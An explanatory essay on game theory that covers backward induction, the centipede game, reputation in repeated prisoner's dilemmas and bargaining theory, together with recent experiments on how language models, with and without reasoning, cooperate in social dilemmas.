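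*Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001) applies a version of this idea to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no fixed last round. Far-sighted players can cooperate in such a game, but defecting forever is also an equilibrium for them. Short forecasts rule out that equilibrium while still allowing cooperation throughout. Bill and Rose face a different problem because they know exactly when they will stop.

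### A small doubt about the other player

Even with unlimited memory and foresight, players need to know a lot about each other to use backward induction. On day 10, Bill only needs to be rational to keep his cap. On day 9, he must also know that Rose is rational, because otherwise he might hope she would reward him on day 10. On day 8, he must also know that she knows he is rational. Each earlier day adds another level, just as each extra messy diner at the barbecue added another ring of the bell. Game theorists usually assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge, which provides enough levels for a game of any length.

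Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, show how much depends on this assumption. Suppose Rose is an ordinary rational player, but Bill thinks there is a small chance that she can only play tit-for-tat. If she ever keeps her cap when tit-for-tat would have handed it over, Bill learns that she isn't limited to tit-for-tat, and both of them keep from then on. While many days remain, she would rather leave him unsure. If Bill cooperates until she first keeps her cap, he loses at most 1 compared with both keeping throughout, but he gains 1 every day if she does play tit-for-tat.

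With the payoffs for the caps and a 10% chance of tit-for-tat, the formulas of Kreps and colleagues imply that Rose acts exactly like a tit-for-tat player as long as more than 82 days are left. There are at most 266 days on which anybody keeps a cap, whether the game lasts a thousand days or a million. Kreps and colleagues say these bounds are loose. At these payoffs, the bounds guarantee nothing about a ten-day game.

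Bill may know that Rose is an ordinary rational player, and Rose may know that he knows. They still cooperate until near the end as long as Bill isn't sure that she knows he knows. Rose keeps up her act even though she knows it isn't fooling him, and he plays along in case she thinks it is.

The kind of doubt matters, though. Suppose Bill's payoffs are common knowledge, and he suspects only that Rose enjoys mutual cooperation, which would change her payoffs in each round. Then both keep their caps throughout. If each has this doubt about the other, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but they may also fail to. If the doubt is instead about whether a player is playing tit-for-tat, there is cooperation in every equilibrium of a long enough game.

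Neyman's *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds also makes cooperation possible. Aumann and Sorin's *Cooperation and bounded recall* (1989) covers repeated games in which one outcome is better for both players than any other. If each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is following a fixed strategy with a limited memory of past moves, the game has equilibria in which neither player randomizes, and all of these give both players close to their best payoff.

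In Kreps and colleagues' model, Rose benefits because Bill suspects that she can play only tit-for-tat. The machine in Slepnev's game would have benefited in a similar way if the human had doubted its power to predict. Rose does better than somebody who really could play only tit-for-tat, because she can still keep her cap at the end. Heller contrasts this with the case where others can see that a player is short-sighted, in which players who really are short-sighted do as well as anybody else.

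### Does backward induction undermine itself?

The philosopher Philip Pettit and the economist Robert Sugden objected in 1989 that backward induction relies on predictions about situations that rational players would never reach. In the centipede game, A takes at node 1 because it expects B to take at node 2. B would take there because it expects A, being rational, to take at node 3. But B chooses at node 2 only if A has passed at node 1, which a rational A was not supposed to do. B then has some reason to doubt either that A is rational or that A sees the game as the argument assumes.

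The doubt doesn't have to be large. B gets 60 by taking at node 2. If B passes, it gets 30 if A takes at node 3, but it can get 120 at node 4 if A passes again. Passing is therefore better for B if it thinks A will pass again with a probability above 1/3. A can anticipate this and pass at node 1, where taking would give it 30. After passing, A gets 20 if B takes and 90 if B passes and A then takes at node 3, so passing is worthwhile if A thinks B will pass with a probability above 1/7.

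The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that A takes at once if it is common knowledge that both players are rational at every node, including nodes that they never reach. These assumptions rule out a pass by A, so the theorem can't be used to work out what B should believe after seeing one. B might treat the pass as a slip unrelated to A's next move, in which case B should take. Or B might treat it as a sign that A tends to pass. Which interpretation is right depends on what B thought about A beforehand, and rationality alone doesn't determine that. Kreps and colleagues avoid the problem by specifying these prior beliefs, so that Bill can update his beliefs about Rose by the ordinary rules of probability whenever she hands over her cap.

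Backward induction seems best understood as showing what happens when players stay certain about each other despite any evidence to the contrary. Two programs that had read each other's code might come close to this certainty, but most people don't.

### What people do

In ten-round prisoner's dilemma experiments by Selten and Stoecker (1986), as Heller summarizes them, players usually cooperated for the first six rounds and began defecting only in the last four. Once either player defected, both almost always defected for the rest of the game. With the payoffs for the caps, six rounds of cooperation followed by four of defection would give each player 16, compared with 10 if both followed backward induction and defected from the start.

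This pattern fits both limited foresight and doubt about the other player. Heller thinks later experiments by Johnson and colleagues (2002) point to limited foresight as the main cause. But Andreoni and Miller tested Kreps and colleagues' model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behavior well.

Chess players seem a good group to test, since they practice looking ahead. In *Field Centipedes* (2009), Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported that 69% of the chess players in their experiment ended a centipede game at the first node, as did every grandmaster who moved first. In a separate laboratory experiment, games between students and chess players ended much earlier than games between students. The students hadn't become better at looking ahead, so the likely reason is that they expected chess players to play differently from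 other students.

Levitt, List and Sadoff found otherwise in *Checkmate* (2011). Only 3.9% of their chess players ended the centipede game at the first node, and none of the 16 grandmasters did. The players also played a game in which they took turns adding small numbers to a running total, and whoever reached 100 won. This game also requires backward induction, but one player's win is the other's loss, so neither can gain by trusting the other. Many of the chess players solved it, and those who did well at it were no more likely to end the centipede game early.

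These results are hard to reconcile, but the counting game helps explain why the centipede game is a poor test of foresight. A player may pass because it can't reason back from the end, because it expects the other player to pass, or because it cares about the other player's payoff. In Saponara and colleagues' version, suppose A values a point for B at more than a fifth of a point for itself. A should then pass at node 1 even if it is certain B will take at node 2, because B's gain of 50 outweighs A's loss of 10.

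### Language models and a known last round

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested how a known end to a game affects the choices of GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model. Two copies of the same model chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and the game stopped after the first attack. The prompt ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, with attacking alone as the best, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Every game could last at most ten periods, but only some of the models were told this. The others were told only that the number of periods was unknown.

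Each version had 80 games. An attack ended 65% of the games when the models didn't know the length, and every game when they knew it was ten periods. Sonnet changed the most, from attacks in none of its 20 games to attacks in all 20. Explicit backward induction appeared in 27.3% of the models' written reasoning when they knew the length and in 1.2% when they didn't. Gemini, for example, reasoned from period 10 back to period 1 and concluded that it should attack immediately.

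The foresight also hurt both sides in many of these games. Both copies attacked at once in 52 of the 80 games with a known end, compared with 27 games when the length was unknown. Each copy ranked this outcome below mutual peace. The prompt gave the current period number every time, so the models did not need to count, and the memory limits that help Bill and Rose would not have helped them.

But unlike in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the first attack ends the game, so neither copy can punish the other later and tit-for-tat cannot work. The prompt also did not specify how much several peaceful periods were worth compared with one successful attack. Many of the models would have attacked anyway, since 51 games ended in the first period when the length was unknown, compared with 60 when it was known. Most of the difference came from games that ended in a later attack when they would otherwise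 have stayed peaceful. Chupilkin also cautions against treating the written reasoning as a direct view of how the models decide.

The centipede experiment by Saponara and colleagues is weaker evidence about foresight, because they ran eight models with reasoning switched off and inferred each choice from the probabilities of the first word of the response. They used the game in the table and a version in which passing at node 6 led to an equal split. Backward induction gives the same answer in both. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B took almost every time at most nodes. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with the equal split, while GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, always took from the third node on.

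Saponara and colleagues also gave the models human participants' answers to a task that measures social value orientation, the weight a person gives to other people's payoffs relative to their own, and told each model to act in line with those answers. The models were generally less likely to take when the answers gave more weight to others. Using the answers reduced the models' average error in matching the human participants' choices by 25% in the original game and by 36% in the version with the equal split. Even so, in the original game, tossing a coin at every node matched the human choices better than all but two of the models did.

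A model's tendency to pass can therefore change a great deal without any change in how far ahead it looks. Taking at once also doesn't show that a model has reasoned back from the end. GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B were two of the three models that behaved most like perfect backward inducers, yet they passed a rules-comprehension test less than 23% of the time.

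## Do reasoning models cooperate less, and is that a loss?

A reasoning model is a language model trained or set to work through a problem at length before it answers. Researchers can often test whether this extra thinking makes a model less cooperative by running the same model, or two closely related ones, with and without it. Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that extra thinking does reduce cooperation. Both relied on the public goods game, a social dilemma for more than two players.

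### The public goods game

Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players, including any who gave nothing. In the version that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, there are seven players with 20 tokens each, and the multiplier is 1.6. If they all share one pool and player $i$ contributes $c_i$, that player ends up with

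$$20 - c_i + \frac{1.6}{7}\sum_j c_j.$$

Each token contributed to the pool becomes 1.6 tokens, split equally among the seven players, so the contributor gets back about 0.23 and loses about 0.77, whatever the others do. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens. If one player contributes nothing while the other six contribute everything, that player ends up with 47.4 and the six with 27.4 each. Contributing nothing is always the best response in a single round, but if everyone does it, each player ends up with 20.

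### Adding reasoning to a model

Li and Shirado used a game for groups of four in which each player had 100 points, could contribute all or none of them, and got back half a point for each point it contributed. GPT-4o, which doesn't normally reason at length, contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When they had it write out 15 steps of reasoning before choosing, it contributed in 33% of trials, and most of the fall came within the first five or six steps. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer reduced its cooperation rate by 57.7%.

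They then compared ten models from five developers, in pairs with and without built-in reasoning. Their prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as Bill and Rose's caps, multiplied by 100. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
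| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |
| Qwen3-30B → with extended thinking | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 |

The reasoning models also gave away less when dividing 100 points between themselves and a partner. Three further games tested whether a model would give up points to punish someone who had behaved badly, with mixed results. In one, where a player took points from a third party, o1 punished that player in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for GPT-4o, but DeepSeek R1 and Claude with extended thinking punished slightly more often than their non-reasoning counterparts.

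Finally, Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds. Groups with only GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups with only o1 agents earned 740. These figures seem to count only what the group gained from the pool, which can't exceed 4,000. Each additional o1 agent lowered the group's total. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5% and fell below 50%, because GPT-4o reduced its contributions by more than o1 increased its own.

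### Paying to enforce cooperation

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents a way to enforce cooperation. In each of 15 rounds, the agents first chose between two groups, each with its own pool. In one group, members could spend further tokens to reward or punish each other after seeing who had contributed. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took away 3. With another 20 tokens per agent for this stage, each agent ended a round with 40 tokens if nobody contributed and 52 if everybody contributed everything and nobody punished.

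Punishment can make contributing the best response, but only narrowly. A free-rider in a group of seven saves 15.4 tokens by giving nothing. If each of the other six spends one token to punish it, it loses 18. If only five do, it loses 15 and comes out 0.4 tokens ahead. Since punishing costs the punisher a token, each member would prefer to leave it to the others, which creates a second social dilemma.

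| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 43.7 |
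| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 |

The first four models are ordinary language models and the other five are reasoning models. Every reasoning model contributed less than every ordinary one. Human participants in the 2006 experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They also punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every language model did the reverse.

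The results for o3-mini don't fit well with the conclusion that reasoning reduces cooperation, because the model contributed more at higher reasoning effort, though it also earned less. With no punishment, an average contribution of 12.6 would give each agent 47.5 tokens per round, but the agents at high effort got only 37. Each punishment token destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from its target, so the agents must have spent between two and three each per round on punishing one another. They lost more through punishment than they could have gained by raising their contributions to the maximum. This was a single run, as was the one for o1-preview, because of the cost.

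### Who bears the loss?

Groups of reasoning models earned less in these experiments, but a group's lower total doesn't show that reasoning harms the player who does it. In Chicken, by contrast, Ann herself bore the loss.

Suppose two people each pick a model to play Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma for them, and each model cooperates at the rate in the table whoever its opponent is. Two copies of GPT-4o would average 195 points each, and two copies of o1 would average 116. If o1 played GPT-4o, o1 would average 274 and GPT-4o would average 37. Each person therefore gains 79 points by picking o1 instead of GPT-4o, whatever the other picks, but this lowers the other person's score. Both would be better off if both picked GPT-4o than if both picked o1, so choosing a model is also a prisoner's dilemma, in which picking o1 is the equivalent of defecting.

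The evidence from repeated play is less clear. In an earlier version of their paper, Li and Shirado wrote that reasoning ultimately leads to "lower earnings even at the individual level". Agents in all-o1 groups earned less than agents in all-GPT-4o groups, but their partners also cooperated less. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds, but a free-rider always earns more than a contributor in the same group.

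Testing whether reasoning leaves the reasoner worse off requires changing one player and keeping its partners the same. If all four players contribute, each gains 100 points per round. If one stops and the others continue, it gains 150. Free-riding makes it worse off only if the other three respond by cutting their average cooperation below two-thirds. Li and Shirado had the right groups for this comparison, some with four GPT-4o agents and others with three GPT-4o agents and one o1, but they don't report it in these terms.

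There are at least three situations in which defecting can cost the defector:

- **Repetition.** If Bill keeps his cap today and Rose responds by keeping hers from then on, he gains 1 today and loses 1 on every later day. Defecting therefore costs him if he expects more than one further day. Backward induction can undo this if both know which day is the last.
- **Partner choice.** If players can see each other's records and choose whom to play with, known defectors may be left with each other. With the caps, they would get 1 per day while cooperators got 2.
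- **Copies.** If everyone uses the same model, its habit of defecting comes back to it through its partners. Each copy would still gain by defecting alone, unless it treats its choice as linked to theirs, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. The loss therefore matters most to a developer or operator who decides how all the copies behave.

The agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* played repeatedly with copies of themselves, so o1-mini's low payoffs are probably the best evidence in these two studies that a reasoning model itself ends up worse off. Even so, a single o1-mini agent that started contributing would have lost up to 15.4 tokens per round unless the others started contributing too.

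### What newer models do

All the models in the 2025 studies are now out of date, and newer ones don't divide neatly into reasoners that defect and non-reasoners that cooperate. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that recent models defect in one-shot dilemmas with or without reasoning. But *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found very large differences between models. It presented AI risks such as arms races as 1,535 short scenarios, in which each of 15 models faced a copy of itself. In the scenarios built as prisoner's dilemmas, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time, compared with 79% for GPT-4o, 59% for GPT-5.2, 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. More capable models weren't consistently more or less cooperative.

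Each model played against a copy of itself, so a model such as Grok ended up worse off, by its own ranking of the outcomes, in nearly all of these scenarios. It would have done better against Claude, so self-play alone can't show whether a model's disposition benefits it.

In repeated games, the size of an own loss depends heavily on the opponent. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, mostly over ten rounds. Across the cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. In the standard prisoner's dilemma in this set, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. A player that always defects, as GPT-5 Nano nearly does, gets the following totals over ten rounds:

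| Opponent | Always defecting | Always cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 10 | 0 |
| Always cooperates | 50 | 30 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 14 | 30 |

A player that always defects against tit-for-tat loses 16 points. This isn't a result of too much reasoning, because a player that correctly predicted tit-for-tat's responses would earn 32 points by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last. Gemini 3 Pro came closer to this pattern, since its cooperation rate fell from 54% in round 9 to zero in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved much like tit-for-tat itself, cooperating after 93% of its opponents' cooperative moves and after 4.5% of their defections.

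Newer reasoning models also seem better at identifying when cooperation benefits them. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents. The models cooperated in 91% of rounds with opponents that rewarded cooperation and forgave some defections, but in only 18% with opponents programmed to exploit them. They also cooperated more with opponents described as cooperative (62%) than with those described as competitive (42%). These models would therefore cooperate less with an agent that had a reputation for defecting, although the experiment didn't let them choose their partners.

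As a check, de Melo and colleagues used a game that resembles the prisoner's dilemma, but in which cooperating gives a player a higher score whatever the other player does. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the three newer models always cooperated. Some of the older models' choices evidently had little to do with the payoffs. GPT-4o once justified defecting as safer against a competitive opponent, although defecting in this game could only lower its own score.

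*SODE* (2026) found a similar sensitivity in groups. Reasoning models cooperated more when 40% of the group were steady cooperators than when none were, while non-reasoning models responded less consistently. This suggests that having some reliable partners might prevent part of the decline that Li and Shirado saw, in which GPT-4o gradually cooperated less after meeting free-riders.

Still, capable models sometimes fail to cooperate even when they get no obvious benefit from it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help each other without losing anything, yet o3 often withheld help and wrote about "leverage" and its bargaining position. Withholding help benefits an agent there only if the other agent offers something in return. Poor results alone aren't evidence of selfishness, though. In the same experiments, GPT-4.1 mini almost never withheld help on purpose but did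 badly because it made mistakes.

Free-riding can hurt the free-rider too when a group must invest before anyone gets a return. In *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games*, agents based on Qwen2.5-7B held back in such a game and their group stagnated, while agents based on Llama3-8B reached the profitable stage. The paper treats Qwen as the stronger reasoner and attributes the stagnation to its rationality. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from two small models that different companies trained on different data. The agents cooperated more when they could exchange specific numerical promises, which suggests that part of the problem was not knowing whether others would invest.

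### Is reasoning the cause?

The best evidence comes from changing how much a single model reasons, and the results vary. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, extended thinking eliminated cooperation in Qwen3-30B but reduced it by only four percentage points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Affonso's data, cooperation went from 39.8% without thinking to 39.3% with it for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 28.5% to 26.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek R1 cooperated slightly more than V3 (36.6% compared with 31.0%).

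The results may differ because Affonso's models knew they would play several rounds and could see what had happened so far, whereas Li and Shirado's comparison used single decisions. Reasoning about a single decision leads fairly directly to defection, but a series of decisions also offers reasons to cooperate. The models without built-in thinking could also write some reasoning before they chose, which would make any difference between them and the reasoning models harder to see.

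Affonso argues that a model's developer predicts its cooperation rate better than its reasoning ability does. The four larger Claude models support this, with cooperation rates between 69% and 72%. But OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 54% and Google's from 8% to 57%, so knowing the developer doesn't help much for those models. The comparison is also uneven, because the larger models played only against fixed strategies while the smaller ones also played against each other.

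Training on textbooks may also explain why reasoning models cooperate less. The prisoner's dilemma is among the most widely discussed games, and the standard answer for a single round is to defect. A model that reasons at length has more opportunity to recognize the game and recall that answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that agents whose cooperation declined appealed to Nash equilibrium much more often than agents whose cooperation grew. However, a model that had only memorized "defect" should have failed de Melo and colleagues' check, and the newer reasoning models passed it every time. They seem to work from the payoffs, at least in simple games.

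The wording of the prompt strongly affects whether models cooperate. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to their prisoner's dilemma and Chicken scenarios, equilibrium play rose by 7.7 percentage points on average, and models chose the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less often. When they removed the story and gave only the payoffs, the models played the equilibrium in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. Most experiments on reasoning present the game as an exchange of points, which may encourage a model to try to maximize its own score. One of the reasoning chains that GPT-4o wrote for Li and Shirado ended with a step about maximizing self-interest, and a model with that aim will defect in a single round whether or not it thinks for longer.

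The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. Cobben and colleagues classified the written reasoning of four models, including the highly cooperative Claude Opus 4.5. Appeals to a player's own payoff were 27 percentage points more common when the outcome was bad for the pair, and appeals to the total benefit were 21 points more common when it was good. This is only a correlation, and the written reasoning may not reflect how a model decides.

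Cooperation can also collapse without any explicit reasoning. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see while preventing it from reasoning before it answered. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one round and 25% when it could see 80. Gemma-3-12B almost always cooperated, however many rounds it could see. A longer record gives a model more information about its partners, including every past defection, so researchers who change both memory and reasoning could easily attribute a change in cooperation to the wrong one.

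### When better reasoners cooperate more

If reasoning helps a player find the strategy that scores highest, it should lead the player to cooperate in games where cooperation scores highest. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which language models and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a fixed chance of ending after each round. Strategies that scored above average gained copies in the next phase. As with the caps, a player who defects against an unforgiving partner loses overall if it can expect more than one further round. The expected number of further rounds is nine at a 10% chance of ending, three at 25%, and one third at 75%.

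The newer models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored more per round than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and they also cooperated more. When the game had a 10% chance of ending after each round, Gemini's cooperation rate rose from 63% in the older model to 85% in the newer one. At 25%, it rose from 47% to 77%. At 75%, where cooperation is rarely worthwhile, GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time and died out, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated only 2% of the time and grew from 2 of the 24 agents to 16.

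Payne and Alloui-Cros compared generations of models, not the same model with and without reasoning, and they ran each tournament only once. Higher scores didn't always lead to growth either. Of the newer models, only OpenAI's gained a larger share of the population at 10%, going from two agents to three. The most successful player in that tournament was a simple program that estimated its opponent's strategy and played the best response to it, growing from two copies to seven. The machine in Slepnev's game lost by doing the same thing, but its opponent knew it was a predictor and chose accordingly. The classic strategies in the tournament followed fixed rules, so none of them could exploit the way the program adapted.

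Studies of people have also linked reasoning to both less and more cooperation. The phrase "spontaneous giving and calculated greed" comes from a 2012 paper by Rand, Greene and Nowak, who found that people who decided quickly in a public goods game were more likely to contribute. Later experiments on fast and slow decisions had mixed results. In 2019, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos grouped participants by intelligence test score and had them play repeated games with an uncertain end. In the prisoner's dilemma, the groups began with similar cooperation rates, but cooperation rose in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones. Intelligence mattered most in games where a player had to weigh an immediate gain against later losses.

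This is good evidence that stronger reasoning needn't undermine cooperation, but it has the same limitation as the comparison between all-GPT-4o and all-o1 groups. The more intelligent participants also had more intelligent partners, so their higher earnings don't show how much each gained from their own ability. A clever player in a group that keeps defecting may have no better option than to defect too.

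## Bargaining and negotiation between unequal agents

Players who cooperate still have to divide what they gain, and here too the more capable side can end up with less. If a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and the seller would accept $15,000, any price in between is better for both than no sale, but every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar less for the seller. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that skill, intelligence and wealth often reduce a negotiator's share of the $5,000 difference, because a negotiator who can't give way may get more than one who can. The essay became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, which is usually cited for the claim that weakness can be a strength.

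### How an inability to concede pays

Suppose the buyer and seller know each other's limits and have reached $18,000. The seller knows the buyer would pay more, and the buyer knows the seller would take less, so neither has a reason to stop there. On Schelling's account, bargaining ends when one side gives way because it believes the other won't. A buyer can create this belief by committing itself not to give way.

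In Schelling's example, the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for a house, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $16,500 would now cost him $21,500, which is more than the $20,000 the house is worth to him. He would rather walk away, so the seller must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The seller accepts, gaining $1,000 and leaving the buyer with a gain of $4,000. The bet makes some of the buyer's options worse and improves none. It helps him only by changing the seller's response, as throwing away the steering wheel helped Ben.

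For this to work, the seller has to believe that the buyer would refuse to pay $16,500 and that nobody can release the buyer from the bet in time. The second belief is fairly easy to undermine, because the third party earns nothing if the house sells for $16,000, and the seller could offer him a small sum to cancel the bet. Schelling's remedy is to bet with so many people that buying them all off would cost too much. The seller also has to learn about the bet while he is still free to lower his price. If he has already bound himself to $19,000, the two demands are incompatible and there is no sale.

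Some negotiators hold positions that prevent them from conceding. Schelling describes a buyer's agent whose board has authorized him to pay $16,000 and can't meet again for months. He also describes union officials who convince their members that any wage below $2 would be a failure. If the officials would lose their posts by accepting $1.60, management has reason to believe them when they refuse it.

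Being unreachable can have a similar effect. If two people bargain by letter and a signed offer is binding, an offer can't deter someone who is known not to receive letters, so the other person has to avoid the clash.

An inability to understand also protects a negotiator from threats. Someone who knows beforehand that the target won't understand a threat has no reason to make it. But once the threatener is committed to carrying it out, the target's ignorance only makes it more likely that both suffer.

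Schelling thought that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. He can see many possible compromises, and the other side may hold out for one. But intelligence and information are still useful for deciding what to demand. Suppose a purchase is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who knows only that the seller's minimum is equally likely to be $15,000 or $17,500. If he binds himself to an offer of $16,000, he gains $4,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $2,000. If he binds himself to $17,500, he always gains $2,500. He would do better than either if he could find out the minimum first. So losing the ability to concede helps a negotiator who is already well informed.

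### When patience helps instead

In economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, neither side can bind itself, and the side that loses less by waiting has the advantage. Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, a period passes and the players swap roles. Each player has a discount factor, which is the value today of a share worth 1 in the next period.

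Let the discount factors be 0.9 for player 1 and 0.8 for player 2. Write $x$ for the share player 1 keeps when it proposes, and $y$ for the share player 2 keeps when it proposes. Player 2 accepts any offer that is at least as good as waiting to propose, which is worth $0.8y$ to it today. Player 1 accepts anything worth at least $0.9x$. A proposer has no reason to offer more than this, so

$$x = 1 - 0.8y \quad\text{and}\quad y = 1 - 0.9x.$$

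Substituting the second equation into the first gives $x = 0.2/0.28$, or about 71%, which makes $y$ about 36%. Player 1 therefore gets 71% if it proposes first and 64% if player 2 does. If both discount factors were 0.9, the first proposer would get about 53%.

In *Binding Agreements I*, Ray (2006) proves that no other division is possible if each player gives its best response at every point in the game, including points that the players never reach. Without that condition, any division can be a Nash equilibrium. For example, each player could insist on half and reject anything less. But if player 2 expects to get half tomorrow, which is worth 40% to it today, it should accept 45% now. Rubinstein's players always reconsider in this way, so they cannot stubbornly reject such offers.

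If player 2 can visibly bind itself to reject any share below 90%, player 1 can take 10% today or get nothing, however long it waits, so its patience no longer helps. The two theories are compatible because Schelling assumes that a player can make a refusal binding, which Rubinstein rules out.

### A small chance that the other side is obstinate

Negotiators are often unsure whether the other side can concede. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) study two players who each might be obstinate, always demanding a fixed share and never accepting less. A flexible player can pretend to be obstinate by making the same demand. Revealing that it is flexible amounts to conceding, because the other player then has even less reason to give way. Rose had a similar reason to keep acting like a tit-for-tat player.

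Levin's lecture notes on the same model, *Bargaining and Reputation* (2006), give a simplified version that is easy to illustrate with numbers. Suppose each player demands 60% of the pie and has a 1% chance of being obstinate, and both discount the future at 5% a day. A flexible player can concede and take 40%, or hold out and hope for 60%. By holding out for a day, it loses 5% of 40, or 2 points, but it gains 20 points if the other player concedes. The expected gain equals the loss when the other player concedes at a rate of 10% a day, and in equilibrium both players concede at this rate. After about 46 days, any flexible player would have conceded. The players fail to agree only if both are obstinate, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

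Because of the delay, a flexible player expects 40% of the pie, no more than it would have got by conceding at once. Two flexible players therefore lose about a fifth of the pie between them. If both had been certain that neither was obstinate, they could have settled immediately for half each.

The player who is more likely to be obstinate does better. If player 1's chance of being obstinate stays at 1% and player 2's falls to 0.1%, player 2 concedes immediately with a probability of 90%. A flexible player 1 then expects 58%, while player 2 still expects 40%. As player 2's chance of being obstinate approaches zero, its probability of conceding immediately approaches one. An agent that everyone knows to be reasonable therefore concedes at once. It does no worse than when both players were equally likely to be obstinate, but it would expect 58% if it had the 1% chance of being obstinate and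 its opponent had the 0.1% chance.

Abreu and Gul prove that if players in this model can choose from a wide range of obstinate demands to imitate, the delay disappears as the probability that a player is really obstinate goes to zero. The more patient player then gets the larger share, because shares are inversely proportional to discount rates. A player that discounts at half the other's rate gets two-thirds. Rubinstein's model gives the same division when the players make offers in quick succession.

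Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the theory in the laboratory by introducing obstinate players, and found that participants did imitate them. Participants also made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than the theory predicts.

### Choosing not to know

A negotiator can also gain by openly refusing to learn what the other side has demanded. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested this at the University of Copenhagen with a demand game like the one Slepnev's machine lost. Player B first decided whether to see player A's claim. A then claimed part of 100 points, and B made a claim after that. A knew B's decision in one version of the game but not in the other. The table shows B's average points.

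| | A knows B's decision | A doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **B sees A's claim** | 31.2 | 33.7 |
| **B doesn't see it** | 46.3 | 21.4 |

Not looking gained B 15 points when A knew about it and lost B 12 when A didn't. A asked for exactly half in 90% of cases when A knew that B wouldn't look, and for 63 on average when A knew that B would.

In theory, A should ask for 99 or 100 when B will see the claim, because B then has nothing to gain by refusing. Most A players claimed much less, and B often responded to a greedy claim by asking for too much, which left both with nothing. This explains why A earned about 46 points whether or not B openly looked. Nearly all of B's gain from not looking came from agreements that would otherwise have failed.

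B players took some time to learn this. When A knew whether B had looked, fewer than 40% of B players refused to look in the first of 15 rounds, compared with more than 85% towards the end. When A didn't know, most B players looked from the start. Players chose for themselves whether to look, so the exact differences may partly reflect which players made each choice. Still, ignorance changed from an advantage to a disadvantage when it was secret, as the theory predicts.

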